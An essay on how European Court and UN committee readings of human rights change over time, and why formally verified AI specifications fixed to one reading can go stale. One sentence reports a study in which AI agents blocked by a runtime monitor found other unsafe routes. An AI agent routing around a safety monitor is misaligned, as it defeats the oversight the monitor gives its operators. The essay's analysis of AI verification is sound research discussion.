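# Changing readings of human rights and fixed formal rules in AI specifications

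## Human rights texts, their interpreters, and specifications a machine can check

In a human rights treaty, states promise to respect certain freedoms of the people under their authority. The treaty's wording rarely changes, but courts and expert committees decide what it requires in particular cases, and their answers shift over the years. A *reading* of a right is what such a body takes the right to require at a given date.

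Some AI researchers want to prove mathematically that an AI system stays within limits that people set beforehand. The proof requires those limits in mathematical form, as a *formal specification*, and human rights are an obvious candidate. But whoever writes the specification has to choose one reading of each right, and the proof covers only that reading. If a court later interprets a right differently, the system may be violating it even though the proof still holds.

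### One article, two answers

An Armenian court sent Bayatyan, a Jehovah's Witness, to prison for refusing military service. He had offered to do civilian service instead, but Armenia had no law providing for it. According to *Dissenting Opinion of Judge Gyulumyan* (Gyulumyan, 2011), he served about ten and a half months of a two-and-a-half-year sentence before leaving prison on parole on 22 July 2003. He complained to the European Court of Human Rights under Article 9 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects freedom of thought, conscience and religion.

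On 27 October 2009 seven judges of the Court rejected that complaint. Following older case-law, they read Article 9 together with Article 4, on forced labour, and concluded that each state could choose whether to recognise conscientious objectors. ICLRS's *Grand Chamber Judgment Issued in Bayatyan v. Armenia* recounts that, on this reading, Article 9 did not apply to the applicant. On 7 July 2011 a larger panel of 17 judges held that the same conviction violated Article 9, although nobody had amended either article in the meantime.

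Commentators disagree a little on whether the Court corrected a mistake or overruled an earlier reading. The earlier reading came from the European Commission of Human Rights, which used to examine applications alongside the Court. Strasbourg Observers (2011), a legal blog, traces it to the Commission's decision on a German Jehovah's Witness who refused both military and civilian service, and treats it as a mistake that the Court finally corrected. Law and Pluralism's *Bayatyan v. Armenia*, a university case note, describes an overruling. The difference matters to anyone who keeps a rulebook because it determines whether the old rule was wrong from the start or only from some date. The Court applied the 2011 reading to a prison term that had ended eight years earlier. Judge Gyulumyan, who sat in both formations, dissented.

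### The European Court and the UN committees

The Convention is a treaty of the Council of Europe, an organisation of European states separate from the European Union. States signed it in Rome on 4 November 1950, and it entered into force on 3 September 1953. The Council's Parliamentary Assembly elects the Court's judges, one for each state party, for a single term of nine years. A single judge rejects clearly inadmissible applications, three judges handle cases covered by well-established case-law, and a Chamber of seven decides most of the rest.

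No application goes directly to the *Grand Chamber*, the Court's 17-judge formation. A Chamber can hand over a case that raises a serious question of interpretation or risks a conflict with an earlier decision. Otherwise, according to the European Court of Human Rights' *Grand Chamber* page, one of the parties can request a referral within three months of the Chamber's judgment, and a panel of five judges accepts or refuses. Mr Bayatyan's case took the second route. Grand Chamber judgments are final, so this is the natural place for the Court to depart from its earlier rulings. It does so openly. *The ECHR in 50 Questions*, a guide by the Court's public relations unit, states plainly that the Convention evolves and refers to the *living instrument* doctrine, the Court's rule that it interprets the Convention in the light of present-day conditions.

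People can bring cases only against states that have ratified the Convention; the Court would declare an application against a company, or against the developer of an AI system, inadmissible. A judgment that finds a violation binds only the state concerned, so the 2011 judgment bound Armenia and no other country. The Committee of Ministers, in which the member governments sit, supervises the state's response. In practice, the Court's reading of the Convention also affects other states, because national courts have to apply the Convention themselves, and a state that ignores what the Court has held about a neighbour can expect the same finding in its own case.

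Members of the United Nations have negotiated a series of human rights treaties, including the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights of 1966 and the Convention against Torture of 1984. Each treaty binds the states that ratify it and is monitored by a committee of independent experts, called a *treaty body*. The committee examines the reports that states must submit, decides individual complaints against states that have accepted the procedure, and publishes *general comments*, which explain how it reads a provision. None of these outputs binds a state the way a judgment of the European Court does, but the committees expect states to take them seriously, and lawyers disagree about how much weight they carry.

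Both systems contain absolute and qualified rights. Nothing can justify interfering with an *absolute* right. For example, Article 3 of the Council of Europe's *European Convention on Human Rights* bans torture and inhuman or degrading treatment or punishment, and lists no exceptions. A state may interfere with a *qualified* right, such as the freedom to manifest a religion under Article 9, if it does so by law and for certain listed aims. The Court then judges whether the interference was proportionate. Even absolute rights need interpretation, because somebody still has to decide whether a given prison cell is degrading.

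### Specification, world model, verifier, certificate

Engineers have long proved properties of aircraft controllers and cryptographic software by mathematical means. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, want to extend the practice to AI systems in general, including very capable ones. Testing alone can find failures, they argue, but cannot show that none remain. They define a *guaranteed safe AI system* as one that comes with a quantitative safety guarantee, which three components produce together:

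- a *safety specification*, a mathematical description of which effects are acceptable;
- a *world model*, a mathematical description of how the system affects its surroundings;
- a *verifier*, which establishes that the system satisfies the specification relative to the world model.

The definition also requires the specification to encode society's criteria for acceptable risk, which "should ideally be determined by collective deliberation". The world model has to cover every future effect relevant to the specification, erring on the side of caution where possible. The verifier has to produce a quantitative assurance, called the *certificate*, such as a proof or a bound on the probability of failure.

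Suppose a conscription office uses an AI system to sort the files of men who refuse to serve and decide which go to the prosecutor. The office wants the system to respect Article 9. Let $P$ be the set of refusals that Article 9 protects. The specification could then require that, for every case $x$, if the system refers $x$ to the prosecutor, then $x$ is not in $P$. In *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, a survey of attempts to verify agents built on large language models, Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026) write the general form of the check as $\pi \models \varphi$, which means that the plan $\pi$, a finite sequence of actions, satisfies the property $\varphi$.

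This specification covers only the system's output for a given input, so the verifier does not need a model of the world. A more ambitious specification, that nobody goes to prison for a protected refusal because of the system, would need a model of what prosecutors and judges do with the files they receive. Most of the properties people care about also depend on outcomes, so a guarantee of them is only as good as the model of how those outcomes come about.

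Dalrymple and colleagues account for errors in the model. Suppose the system provably meets its specification over $n$ steps in the model, and the model is wrong with probability at most $\epsilon$ at each step. Then the system meets the specification in the real world with probability at least $(1-\epsilon)^n$. If $\epsilon$ is one in ten thousand and $n$ is a thousand, this bound is about 0.90. That would be too low for a nuclear plant, but an explicit number at least lets people judge whether the guarantee is good enough.

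The formula contains no term for an error in the specification. Under the Court's reading of October 2009, Article 9 protects no refusal of military service, so in the conscription office example the set $P$ is empty. The condition "if the system refers $x$, then $x$ is not in $P$" is then true of every possible system, including one that refers every objector for prosecution, and a verifier would be right to certify that system at once. Under the reading of July 2011, $P$ includes objectors with sufficiently serious and cogent convictions in a state that offers no civilian alternative, so the same system violates the specification the first time it refers someone like Mr Bayatyan. The old certificate remains a valid proof, but only for the specification in which $P$ is empty.

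Systems engineers distinguish *verification* from *validation*. The glossary of *The Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025), a statement of research priorities from a conference of more than a hundred participants, defines verification by the question "did I build the system right?" and validation by the question "did I build the right system?" Whether $P$ matches what Article 9 requires is a matter of validation, and verification does not address it.

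Dalrymple and colleagues, who proposed guaranteed safe AI, recognise this problem. They call "harm" a vague predicate because people dispute whether someone has been harmed in edge cases, and "degrading" is surely at least as vague. They also warn against replacing the vague word with a measurable stand-in. A stand-in may track the real thing well in ordinary circumstances but stop tracking it once a capable system optimises for it, so the specification may need to be very accurate to be useful. Among other things, they suggest verifying against several specifications at once, or against a probability distribution over them.

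They also rank specifications on a scale from 0 to 7, by how much safety each would give if it worked. Hand-written rules for narrow, tractable properties sit at level 3. At level 4 the top layer is logic, but neural networks supply the meaning of some human concepts. Level 7 would encode everything that humans might want in all contexts. Engineers could encode a right like Article 3 at level 3, as a handful of explicit prohibitions, or at level 4, with a network that has learned from past judgments what counts as degrading. In both cases they commit to a reading of the right, though it is harder to see which reading when they use a network.

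### Why human rights

One argument for using human rights as the limits comes from the demand for collective deliberation. A treaty that governments negotiated and ratified has a much stronger claim to other people's agreement than a list of forbidden outcomes invented by an engineer. It also comes with decided cases and an institution that resolves disputes about its meaning. In *Safeguarded AI*, the programme thesis of a British research effort discussed below, Ammann hopes for specifications close to "what affected publics would endorse on reflection". Human rights law is arguably the closest thing to that already in writing.

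Human rights prohibitions also fit a technical requirement from Dalrymple and colleagues, that a system should be able to satisfy its specification completely and so reach a point where it has no reason to push further. A system instructed to maximise human welfare never reaches that point, whereas one that subjects nobody to degrading treatment has fully complied with the prohibition on such treatment. Because the right is absolute, the system also cannot trade it off against other goals.

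Human rights texts are far from a perfect fit for formal specifications. The Convention addresses states, so a developer who adopts Article 3 as a limit borrows a duty that the Court has developed only for governments. Many of those duties require action, such as investigating a death in custody, which is very different from avoiding a list of forbidden outputs. Qualified rights have to be weighed against competing interests. A bigger problem is that the Convention's legitimacy rests partly on the Court's continuing interpretation, which a formula copied down on one date leaves out.

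### How far the work had got by late 2026

Nobody was close to certifying an AI system against a human right. The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) runs the programme that follows the guaranteed-safe idea most directly. It began in 2024 under Dalrymple, and ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page lists its budget as £59 million. The original plan was to demonstrate AI with mathematical guarantees in safety-critical industries, then use those demonstrations to build a consensus that powerful AI should be deployed only behind a "gatekeeper" that checks it.

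That plan shrank in November 2025, when the programme abandoned its machine-learning branch, for which it had set aside £18 million. Dalrymple explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that frontier models had improved faster than he expected, so many of the capabilities he had meant to fund would probably arrive anyway. Ammann, who now directs the programme, said in May 2026 that it had also changed course because timely international agreement on a gatekeeper had become less likely. The £18 million went into general tools for modelling and proof, and the programme, due to end in late 2027, turned first to cybersecurity. In September 2026 ARIA opened a call for teams to build security-critical software with machine-checked proofs in eight-week sprints, while a separate team attacks the results.

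Cybersecurity is a sensible place to start. Formally verified components, including the seL4 microkernel, have withstood sustained attack, including on a crewed helicopter. Specifications in this field are also more stable than law, because courts don't reinterpret requirements such as "this program cannot read that memory." Ammann's list of possible applications ranges from compilers to vaccine supply chains but includes no legal rights. She does expect specifications to become the weak point. She writes that as machines take over the search for proofs, trust concentrates in the specifications and the assumptions around them, which humans will have to audit.

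The wider field has achieved less. Delgrange (2026) points out in *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* that methods for constructing a provably correct policy still need an explicit and finite model of the environment. We have no such model of a border post or a prison. Dantas and colleagues reviewed 38 studies and found no system that gives formally grounded guarantees for the whole plan of a language-model agent. They identify specification as the bottleneck. On one benchmark, between 24.8 and 34.2 per cent of language models' translations from ordinary language into a formal planning language had the right meaning. I would not rely on the exact figures, and neither do they, because seven of their nine main claims get the lowest grade of certainty and newer models may well do better. But even a better model would be harder to check on a disputed right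 than on a benchmark, because there is no agreed correct answer to compare its translation with.

Enforcement while the system runs is more developed, but its guarantees cover only single steps or short sequences. In one study of agents that carry out customer transactions, a monitor blocked 94 per cent of unsafe actions. The agents found other unsafe routes, so in most settings they completed fewer than 5 per cent of their tasks both safely and correctly.

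## How the European Court changes its reading of a right

The living instrument doctrine comes from the case of Anthony Tyrer. In March 1972 a juvenile court on the Isle of Man sentenced Tyrer, aged 15, to three strokes of the birch for assaulting another pupil. The following month, after he lost his appeal, two policemen held him over a table while a third beat him on the bare skin. The island, a dependency of the British Crown with its own parliament, still allowed its courts to impose corporal punishment, which England, Wales and Scotland had abolished as a criminal sentence in 1948. Tyrer complained that the punishment was degrading and therefore violated Article 3.

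In *Tyrer v. The United Kingdom* (1978), the European Court of Human Rights held by six votes to one that judicial birching on the Isle of Man was degrading. Any criminal punishment humiliates people somewhat, so the judges had to add a test that is not in the Convention's text. The humiliation must reach a particular level and exceed what punishment usually involves, given all the circumstances. The island's Attorney-General argued that birching did not outrage local opinion. The Manx parliament had voted 31 to 1 to keep it, and 31,000 of roughly 45,000 voters had signed a petition in its favour. The judges replied that the islanders might have thought birching an effective deterrent precisely because it was degrading. They then called the Convention "a living instrument" that must be interpreted in light of present-day conditions, and said they could not ignore the standards of penal policy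 that member states commonly accepted.

The judges cited no survey of those standards. They observed only that the great majority of member states did not appear to use judicial corporal punishment, and that in some it had never existed in modern times. In *A Living Instrument*, a speech at a seminar of the Court, Lawson (2020) points out that the judges stated as fact that the Convention should follow present-day thinking, although this was a choice and nothing expressly obliged them to read it that way. Hardly anyone minded at the time. The British government accepted the approach, and the official summary in the Convention's yearbook did not include the phrase "living instrument".

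*Tyrer* was probably easier to decide because the Court had never ruled on what makes a punishment degrading, so it departed only from whatever people had thought in 1950. In later cases, applicants asked the Court to abandon its own recent rulings, which is much harder.

### From the text to a new reading

The Court has never published a procedure for changing its reading of a right. Its judgments still follow a fairly stable sequence of stages, though the judges sometimes merge or skip some.

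The Court starts with the text and its purpose. Since the 1970s it has followed Articles 31 to 33 of the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties. Under Article 31, an interpreter must take the ordinary meaning of the words in their context and in light of the treaty's object and purpose, and must consider any later agreement or practice of the parties that bears on the meaning. Under Article 32, the interpreter may consult the drafting records to confirm that meaning, or to determine it when Article 31 leaves the meaning obscure or leads to an absurd result. Article 33 covers treaties in more than one language. The English and French texts of the European Convention have equal authority, so where they differ the Court looks for a meaning that reconciles them.

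The Vienna rules often leave several defensible meanings. Scholars use the term "evolutive interpretation" for what the living instrument doctrine permits. In *The Democratic Legitimacy of Evolutive Interpretation by the European Court* (2019), Sonnleitner argues that it is a principle judges use to choose among those meanings, rather than a way of finding out what a provision means. On her account, the principle favours meanings closer to today's conceptions over those closer to the drafters'.

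The Court usually justifies adopting a newer meaning by looking at what states do. Dzehtsiarou, in *European Consensus and the Evolutive Interpretation of the European Convention* (2011), defines European consensus as general agreement among the majority of member states on certain rules and principles, identified through comparative research into national and international law and practice. He describes its effect as a rebuttable presumption, meaning that the Court leans towards the majority's solution unless the state before it has a good reason to differ. In *Ünal Tekeli v. Turkey*, for example, Turkey appeared to be the last state in Europe that did not let a married woman keep her maiden name, had no adequate justification, and lost. A state may win if it has a particularly strong justification, which can draw on the moral sensitivity of the subject or the country's history and politics.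 The Court has never set an exhaustive list of these factors.

When a problem is new, there may be no national practice for the Court to compare. Lawson distinguishes cases like *Tyrer*, where the Court responds to a trend in national law, from cases like *Szabó and Vissy v. Hungary* (2016), where it called for stronger protection of private life because mass surveillance had become technically possible. In cases of the second kind, the judges have to persuade people that human dignity is at stake, and comparing national laws helps little.

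The *margin of appreciation* is the room that the Court leaves a state to make its own decision about a right. The less the member states agree, the wider the margin, and the more likely the Court is to accept what the government has done. The margin matters most for qualified rights and for duties to take positive steps, where the Court asks whether the state has struck a fair balance between the individual and the community. It matters much less under an absolute prohibition. In *Tyrer*, the judges held that the island could not use the birch even if it could not keep order otherwise.

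The Court is free to depart from its own precedents, but it normally follows them for the sake of legal certainty and equal treatment. In 1990 it said that it would need "cogent reasons" to depart from them, such as the need to keep its interpretation in line with changes in society.

### Four British cases on gender recognition

A series of complaints by transgender people against the United Kingdom shows the whole method most clearly. British law fixed a person's legal sex at birth. Someone who had transitioned could change their name, passport and driving licence, but officials would not alter the birth register. The original entry determined whom that person could marry. The applicants relied on Article 8, which protects private and family life, and on Article 12, the right to marry.

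| Case | Article 8 | Article 12 | How the Court described other states' laws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rees, 1986 | No violation, 12 to 3 | No violation, unanimous | Little common ground, law in transition |
| Cossey, 1990 | No violation, 10 to 8 | No violation, 14 to 4 | Some developments, same diversity |
| Sheffield and Horsham, 1998 | No violation, 11 to 9 | No violation, 18 to 2 | No common approach to the consequences |
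| Christine Goodwin, 2002 | Violation, unanimous | Violation, unanimous | Continuing international trend |

In the *Case of Rees v. The United Kingdom* (1986), a trans man asked for a corrected birth certificate. The majority noted that several states allowed this and others did not, concluded that the margin of appreciation was wide, and declined to make Britain rebuild its registration system. The three dissenters thought a modest change would be enough, and in their opinion, reproduced by the legal database Lexploria, they proposed a note in the register and a short certificate showing only the new identity. The majority accepted that the distress was serious and told the government to keep the law under review.

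Four years later Caroline Cossey, a model who wanted to marry a man, brought much the same complaint. In 1989 a resolution of the European Parliament and a recommendation of the Council of Europe's Parliamentary Assembly had both urged states to harmonise their laws. Somewhat oddly, the majority relied on the reports behind these two texts to infer that practice was as diverse as it had been in 1986. Some of the dissenters expressly rejected that paragraph of the judgment, as their opinion on Lexploria shows, and others wrote that public opinion had changed significantly. One could fairly read the same two documents as evidence of a trend or as evidence that the trend was still limited.

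In 1992 the Court found a violation in *B. v. France* without changing its reading. It held that life was harder for a trans woman in France, because French officials updated civil status records throughout a person's life and many everyday documents revealed the recorded sex. So a government can lose under the old reading if the facts against it are strong enough, and anyone who looks only at outcomes could easily mistake such a loss for a new reading.

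By 1998 the Court had better numbers from Liberty, a British civil liberties organisation, which had surveyed 37 countries for it and found that only four, including the United Kingdom, allowed no change to the birth certificate. In *Sheffield and Horsham v The United Kingdom* (1998) the majority was still not satisfied, replying that states had no common approach to the consequences of recognition for marriage, parentage, privacy or data protection. It also criticised the government for apparently doing nothing to keep the law under review since *Rees*.

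Christine Goodwin's case reached the Grand Chamber four years later. Because the state classed her as a man, she had to pay national insurance contributions until 65, whereas women could stop at 60. She also feared that her employer would trace her past through her insurance number. On 11 July 2002 the Grand Chamber unanimously found in her favour, as Morawa recounts in an article on the judgment, *The 'Common European Approach', 'International Trends', and the Evolution of Human Rights*.

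The Court openly changed which evidence it thought important. It accepted that states still had no common approach to the consequences of recognition, and said this was hardly surprising with 43 states. It gave this less weight than the continuing international trend towards recognition, and cited Australia and New Zealand as well as European countries. Its other reasons were about Britain. The National Health Service had paid for Goodwin's surgery while the law did not recognise the result, which the Court found incoherent. Officials already made exceptions to the birth register for adopted children. A government working group had reported on the problem in 2000, and ministers had not acted on its report. The Court saw no concrete harm to the public from recognition, and decided that the state's margin covered how to recognise a change of gender but no longer whether to do so. Parliament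 passed the Gender Recognition Act in 2004.

None of these reasons was decisive alone, and most of them had been available in 1998. The Court had also changed, because a new full-time Court with many new judges replaced the old part-time one in November 1998. The minority was a sizeable share of the bench in 1990, stayed at about that size in 1998, and then became the whole bench, so the votes don't show a gradual shift in opinion. It isn't possible to tell from the judgments alone how much of the change came from new evidence and how much from new judges.

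### Why counting states does not predict the answer

An engineer might want to automate this method so that a formal specification changes whenever the law does. The obvious rule would change the reading once $n/N$ reaches some threshold $t$, where $n$ is the number of states that recognise the claimed right and $N$ is the number surveyed.

The British cases rule this out. In 1998, 33 of 37 states (about 0.89) allowed some change to the birth certificate and the Court kept its reading, so $t$ would have to be higher than 0.89. In *Goodwin*, Liberty reported that 54 per cent of the states allowed a trans person to marry in their acquired gender, 14 per cent did not, and the position in the rest was unclear. The Court acknowledged that fewer states allowed such marriages than recognised the change of gender, but still found a violation of Article 12. So $t$ would also have to be 0.54 or lower,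 and no number satisfies both conditions.

A threshold does not explain the change even if the judges in 1998 were counting states that agreed on the consequences of recognition. In 2002 the Court saw no more agreement of this kind but gave this count less weight, so its decision depended mostly on what it chose to count.

Other cases also suggest that the degree of consensus among states does not by itself decide the outcome. In Bayatyan's case, on conscientious objection, the Grand Chamber noted that only Armenia and four other states made no provision for objectors at the time, and called this nearly a consensus. The proportion of hold-outs was about the same as in the survey that had failed to persuade the Court in 1998. In *A, B and C v. Ireland* (2010), on abortion, the Court found a consensus among a substantial majority of states in favour of broader access than Irish law allowed,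 but still left Ireland a wide margin because the question was morally sensitive.

Software could track national legislation and warn people that the Court's reading of a right may change. Given enough past cases, it might predict judgments fairly well. But formal verification requires a definition of what the right requires, and a forecast of the Court's judgments does not provide one. There is no published function from the state of European law to the Court's reading that an engineer could write down and prove properties of.

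### The limit in Johnston

The Court has set at least one limit on how far it will change its reading of a right. Roy Johnston had separated from his wife in the 1960s and had a daughter with another woman, whom he could not marry because the Irish constitution banned divorce. In *Johnston and Others v. Ireland* (December 1986), the couple argued that Articles 8 and 12 now required the state to make divorce possible. By then almost every other member state allowed divorce.

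The Court refused by 16 votes to one. It held that the ordinary meaning of a right to marry covers forming a marriage but not dissolving one. The drafting records showed that the drafters had modelled Article 12 on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights but had deliberately left out its reference to equal rights at the dissolution of a marriage. The Court said it could not use evolutive interpretation to derive a right that the Convention did not contain at the outset, particularly where the omission was deliberate. But it held unanimously that the daughter's inferior legal status as a child born outside marriage violated Article 8.

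The Court has kept to this limit in divorce cases. Irish voters removed their country's constitutional ban on divorce in a 1995 referendum, without a ruling from the Court requiring it, and in *Babiarz v. Poland* (2017) the Court repeated that the Convention contains no right to divorce.

As a general limit, *Johnston* is less firm than it sounds, because much depends on how one describes the claim. The 1950 Convention did not include a right to have the state recognise a change of gender, but the Court treated that right as part of "private life", which the Convention did include. Even explicit wording may lose its effect. Article 2 permits the death penalty, but in *Al-Saadoon and Mufdhi v. the United Kingdom* (2010) the Court took the near-universal ratification of a protocol against it, together with state practice, as a strong indication that the states had amended the Article to remove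 that exception. *Johnston* works best where the drafting records show that the drafters considered and rejected the exact right, and such records are rare.

### Did the states agree to this?

Critics object that the judges are making law that the member states never accepted. The dispute has been especially bitter in Britain since 2005, when the Grand Chamber held in *Hirst v. the United Kingdom* that a blanket ban on prisoners voting violated the Convention. Some of the objection's premises are stronger than others.

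One objection to the Court's changing readings begins from the principle that a treaty binds a state only because the state consented to it. Defenders of the Court accept this principle, but Theil (2017), in *Is the 'Living Instrument' Approach of the European Court of Human Rights*, answers that the states consented to more than a list of rights. Under Article 32 they gave the Court authority to interpret the Convention, and under Article 46 they undertook to abide by its judgments. These articles give the Court the final say but, as Theil concedes, do not establish which method it should use.

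The critics then claim that states accepted the rights in 1950 as people understood them at the time. Kevin Mangan, the Irish member of the European Commission of Human Rights, made this argument in *Tyrer* before the case reached the Court. According to Lawson's summary of his dissent, Mangan thought one should look at how the negotiating countries punished young people at the time, and at the great evils that the treaty was mainly directed against. Sir Gerald Fitzmaurice, the British judge, had made a similar argument in *Golder v. the United Kingdom* (1975). Dzehtsiarou reports that Fitzmaurice thought states cannot be expected to comply with an obligation that nobody has articulated or defined.

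Treaty law gives fairly good support to modern readings of the European Convention. *The Convention as a Living Instrument* (Bjorge, 2017) cites a dispute between Costa Rica and Nicaragua over an 1858 river treaty, in which the International Court of Justice had to decide what the treaty's word for commerce covered. That court held in 2009 that parties who use a generic term in a treaty meant to last a very long time must, as a general rule, be presumed to have intended its meaning to evolve. "Degrading" and "private life" look like generic terms of this kind. On this view, a modern reading carries out the original intention, which was to adopt a standard rather than a fixed list of practices. Critics can rebut the presumption with evidence, but according to Theil they haven't found any, because the drafting records do not deal with methods of interpretation.

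Fitzmaurice also conceded, in a footnote to his *Tyrer* dissent, that Article 3 does not define its terms, so the Court must inevitably supply a meaning from outside the text. He objected to the meaning the majority supplied. He thought that people had never generally considered it degrading to beat a juvenile, as opposed to an adult, and he admitted that his own schooldays might have influenced his view.

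A further premise is that the new readings impose new obligations rather than apply old ones to new facts. In a 2013 lecture that Theil discusses, Lord Sumption, then a judge of the UK Supreme Court, argued that the drafters devised Article 8 against the surveillance of totalitarian states, and that the Court has stretched it to immigration, abortion, homosexuality and landlord and tenant law without any warrant in its language. Theil replies that the article protects "everyone" and that nobody can define private life exhaustively. That seems right, but such open wording hardly settles what the article covers. Bjorge quotes a helpful test from another British judge, Lord Bingham. An old Act about dogs cannot apply to cats, but it can apply to animals that people regard as dogs now but did not when Parliament passed it. Everyone in this dispute accepts that distinction, but they disagree about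 whether *Goodwin* or *Hirst* applied an old obligation to new facts or imposed a new one.

The most lasting objection is about democracy. In *Tyrer*, Fitzmaurice warned against turning Article 3 into "a vehicle of indirect penal reform". According to Sonnleitner, Sumption would let judges overrule elected governments in cases of real oppression and leave other moral disagreements to politics, while the legal philosopher John Finnis would not allow even that exception. Both think citizens should vote to settle reasonable disagreements about which rights people should have.

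Dzehtsiarou replies that European consensus is built out of decisions by elected bodies, so a Court that follows it is not imposing the judges' private opinions. This is a good answer to the charge of arbitrariness, but it is less convincing for a voter on the Isle of Man, whose own parliament had decided 31 to 1 the other way and who never had a vote for any other parliament. The argument is weakest for the Court's boldest readings, such as *Goodwin*, where the judges played down the lack of a common European approach. Sonnleitner, who defends the Court overall, doesn't think any general answer is enough and argues that the legitimacy of each evolutive reading has to be established separately.

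Governments have accepted this doctrine. Lawson counts 18 parties to the Convention when the Court decided *Tyrer* and 29 that joined afterwards, knowing of the doctrine. The United Kingdom accepted individual petitions in 1966, when this was still optional, and Theil notes that it kept renewing its consent. In the Copenhagen Declaration of 2018, the member states affirmed that the Court interprets the Convention under the Vienna rules while giving "appropriate consideration to present-day conditions". They have also pushed back, using Protocol No. 15, in force since 2021, to add the margin of appreciation to the Convention's preamble.

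All this is strong evidence that states accept the living instrument doctrine, and it is enough to answer the claim that the Court acts unlawfully whenever it applies the doctrine. It is much weaker evidence that states accept any particular reading. British governments never rejected the doctrine, yet they left *Hirst* unimplemented for more than a decade. The Committee of Ministers closed the case in 2018, after the government had agreed to let some prisoners on temporary release vote, but the ban itself remained law.

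## How UN committees restate rights, and with what authority

The UN treaty bodies write their general comments in numbered paragraphs and without a dispute to decide, which the European Court never does. Anyone who has to turn a right into rules would rather start from such a text, even though it isn't binding, than from decades of judgments that revise one another.

The Human Rights Committee, made up of 18 experts elected by the states, monitors the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights. Article 40 of the Covenant lets the committee send the states general comments but sets no procedure for writing them, so the members devised their own. Their general comment on the right to life took more than three years. They held a public discussion in July 2015 and appointed two members, Nigel Rodley and Yuval Shany, as rapporteurs to prepare a draft. The members reviewed the draft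 paragraph by paragraph in public meetings, invited comments from governments, campaigners and academics, and reviewed it again before adopting it in the autumn of 2018. The UN issued it the following September as the Human Rights Committee's *General comment no. 36* (2019).

The Human Rights Committee's members worked closely on the wording of *General comment No. 36 on article 6*. In a revised draft, the rapporteur wrote that states may not suspend the right to life even in armed conflict "and other public emergencies". The final text adds "that threaten the life of the nation". This changes little in law, because the Covenant allows states to suspend rights only in such emergencies, but the comment now follows the treaty's own wording.

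A general comment stands until the Human Rights Committee replaces it. In the first sentence of the new one, the Committee replaced both *General Comment 6* (1982) and *General comment No. 14* (1984), which dealt with nuclear weapons. The change of text therefore has a clear date, which the European Court rarely provides. But there is no list of what changed, so readers have to compare the versions themselves.

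### What the right to life required in 1982 and in 2018

General Comment 6 has seven short paragraphs. In it the Human Rights Committee warned against interpreting the right to life narrowly, then dealt mainly with war, killings by security forces, disappearances and the death penalty. General Comment 36 has 70 paragraphs, and in it the Committee asks much more of states.

| Subject | General Comment 6 (1982) | General Comment 36 (2018) |
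|---|---|---|
| Crimes that may carry the death penalty | The "most serious crimes", so that execution is "a quite exceptional measure" | Only crimes of extreme gravity that involve intentional killing |
| Sending someone to a country where they face a capital charge | No requirement | A state that has abolished the death penalty must first obtain credible and effective assurances against its imposition |
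| Abortion | No requirement | States must provide safe, legal and effective access where the woman's life or health is at risk, or where continuing the pregnancy would cause her substantial pain or suffering |

The first change makes the rule much easier to check. A program can test whether a charge includes an intentional killing, but it cannot test for "quite exceptional". The abortion paragraph makes checking harder, because "substantial pain or suffering" is an *open-textured* term, one whose definition does not settle in advance how it applies to new cases. The Committee gives examples (rape, incest, a pregnancy that is not viable) but does not say the list is complete.

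The Committee had reached many of these conclusions before 2018, in individual complaints and in its remarks on states' reports. The bar on sending people to face execution dates from 2003, so for fifteen years the Committee applied a rule that General Comment 6, its published statement on the right to life, did not mention. An engineer who accurately copied General Comment 6 in 2010 would therefore have misstated the right to life as the Committee was applying it.

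### Kindler and Judge

That rule came from two complaints against Canada. Joseph Kindler had escaped from custody in Pennsylvania after a jury recommended the death penalty for a murder, and Canadian police caught him in Quebec. Canada had abolished the death penalty except for some military offences. Its extradition treaty allowed it to ask for an assurance that the United States would not execute him, but Canada handed him over in September 1991 without asking for one.

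In *Kindler v. Canada* (1993), a majority of the Committee found no violation. Article 6 of the Covenant allows the death penalty for the most serious crimes, within limits, in countries that have not abolished it. The majority therefore asked whether extradition exposed Kindler to a real risk that the United States would violate Article 6. They thought it did not, because he was an adult whom a court had convicted of premeditated murder. They also did not accept that Canada's own abolition of the death penalty obliged it to refuse extradition or to seek assurances that he would not be executed.

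Roger Judge had also escaped in Pennsylvania, after being sentenced to death for two murders. He served a sentence for robbery in Canada, and in August 1998 Canada deported him, again without assurances. In *Judge v. Canada* (2003), the Committee held that this violated his right to life.

The members acknowledged that they ought to be consistent, but said that exceptional situations can call for a review, particularly on the right to life. Ten years had passed since *Kindler*, and they saw a broadening international consensus for abolition. The Supreme Court of Canada had also ruled in 2001 that the government must seek assurances in all but exceptional cases. The members called the Covenant a "living instrument," a phrase they took from the European Court.

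The Committee also argued from the text. The exception for executions begins with the words "In countries which have not abolished the death penalty". The Committee now held that only those countries can rely on it, so Canada, which had abolished the death penalty, had to comply with the plain rule that everyone has a right to life. The Covenant had the same wording in 1993, when some of the dissenters in *Kindler* made much the same argument. New Committee members, as well as new events, may explain the change, as in the British gender recognition cases.

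The Committee admitted that its new reading has an odd consequence, since a country that still has the death penalty may send a person to a place where an abolitionist country may not. The lawfulness of a removal now depends on whether the sending state has abolished the death penalty, which made no difference in *Kindler*. Canada had deported Judge five years before the Committee changed its reading, in line with the one it held at the time.

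### "Great weight"

Governments have often told the Committee that it cannot bind them. In 1994 it claimed the power to decide which reservations to the Covenant are valid. The United States answered that the Covenant gives the Committee no authority to issue binding interpretations, and Britain and France also objected. In a 2008 draft, the Committee suggested that its accumulated decisions might count as "subsequent practice", which under the Vienna rules on treaties means conduct showing that the parties themselves agree on an interpretation. Several governments protested, and the Committee removed the passage.

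In its 2018 conclusions on subsequent practice, the International Law Commission, a UN body of lawyers that codifies international law, said that an expert committee's statement may prompt states to agree on a reading or may refer to an agreement they already have. In both cases, what counts is the states' agreement, which is separate from the committee's statement. The Commission added that a state's silence about a reading should not be presumed to mean that it accepts it. It left open what else the committees' work contributes.

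The International Court of Justice, which decides disputes between states, has gone somewhat further in the committees' favour. *Ahmadou Sadio Diallo* (2010) concerned a Guinean businessman whom the Congolese authorities detained for 66 days and expelled in January 1996. The judges held that the expulsion violated the Covenant because the authorities had neither followed Congolese law nor let Diallo put his case. They wrote that they should "ascribe great weight" to the Human Rights Committee's interpretation, although they were "in no way obliged" to model their own on it. They explained that individuals and states are entitled to clarity, consistency and legal security.

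By that point in the judgment, however, the judges had already worked out what the Covenant required, and they cited the Committee to support their reading. The case doesn't show what happens when judges and the Committee disagree.

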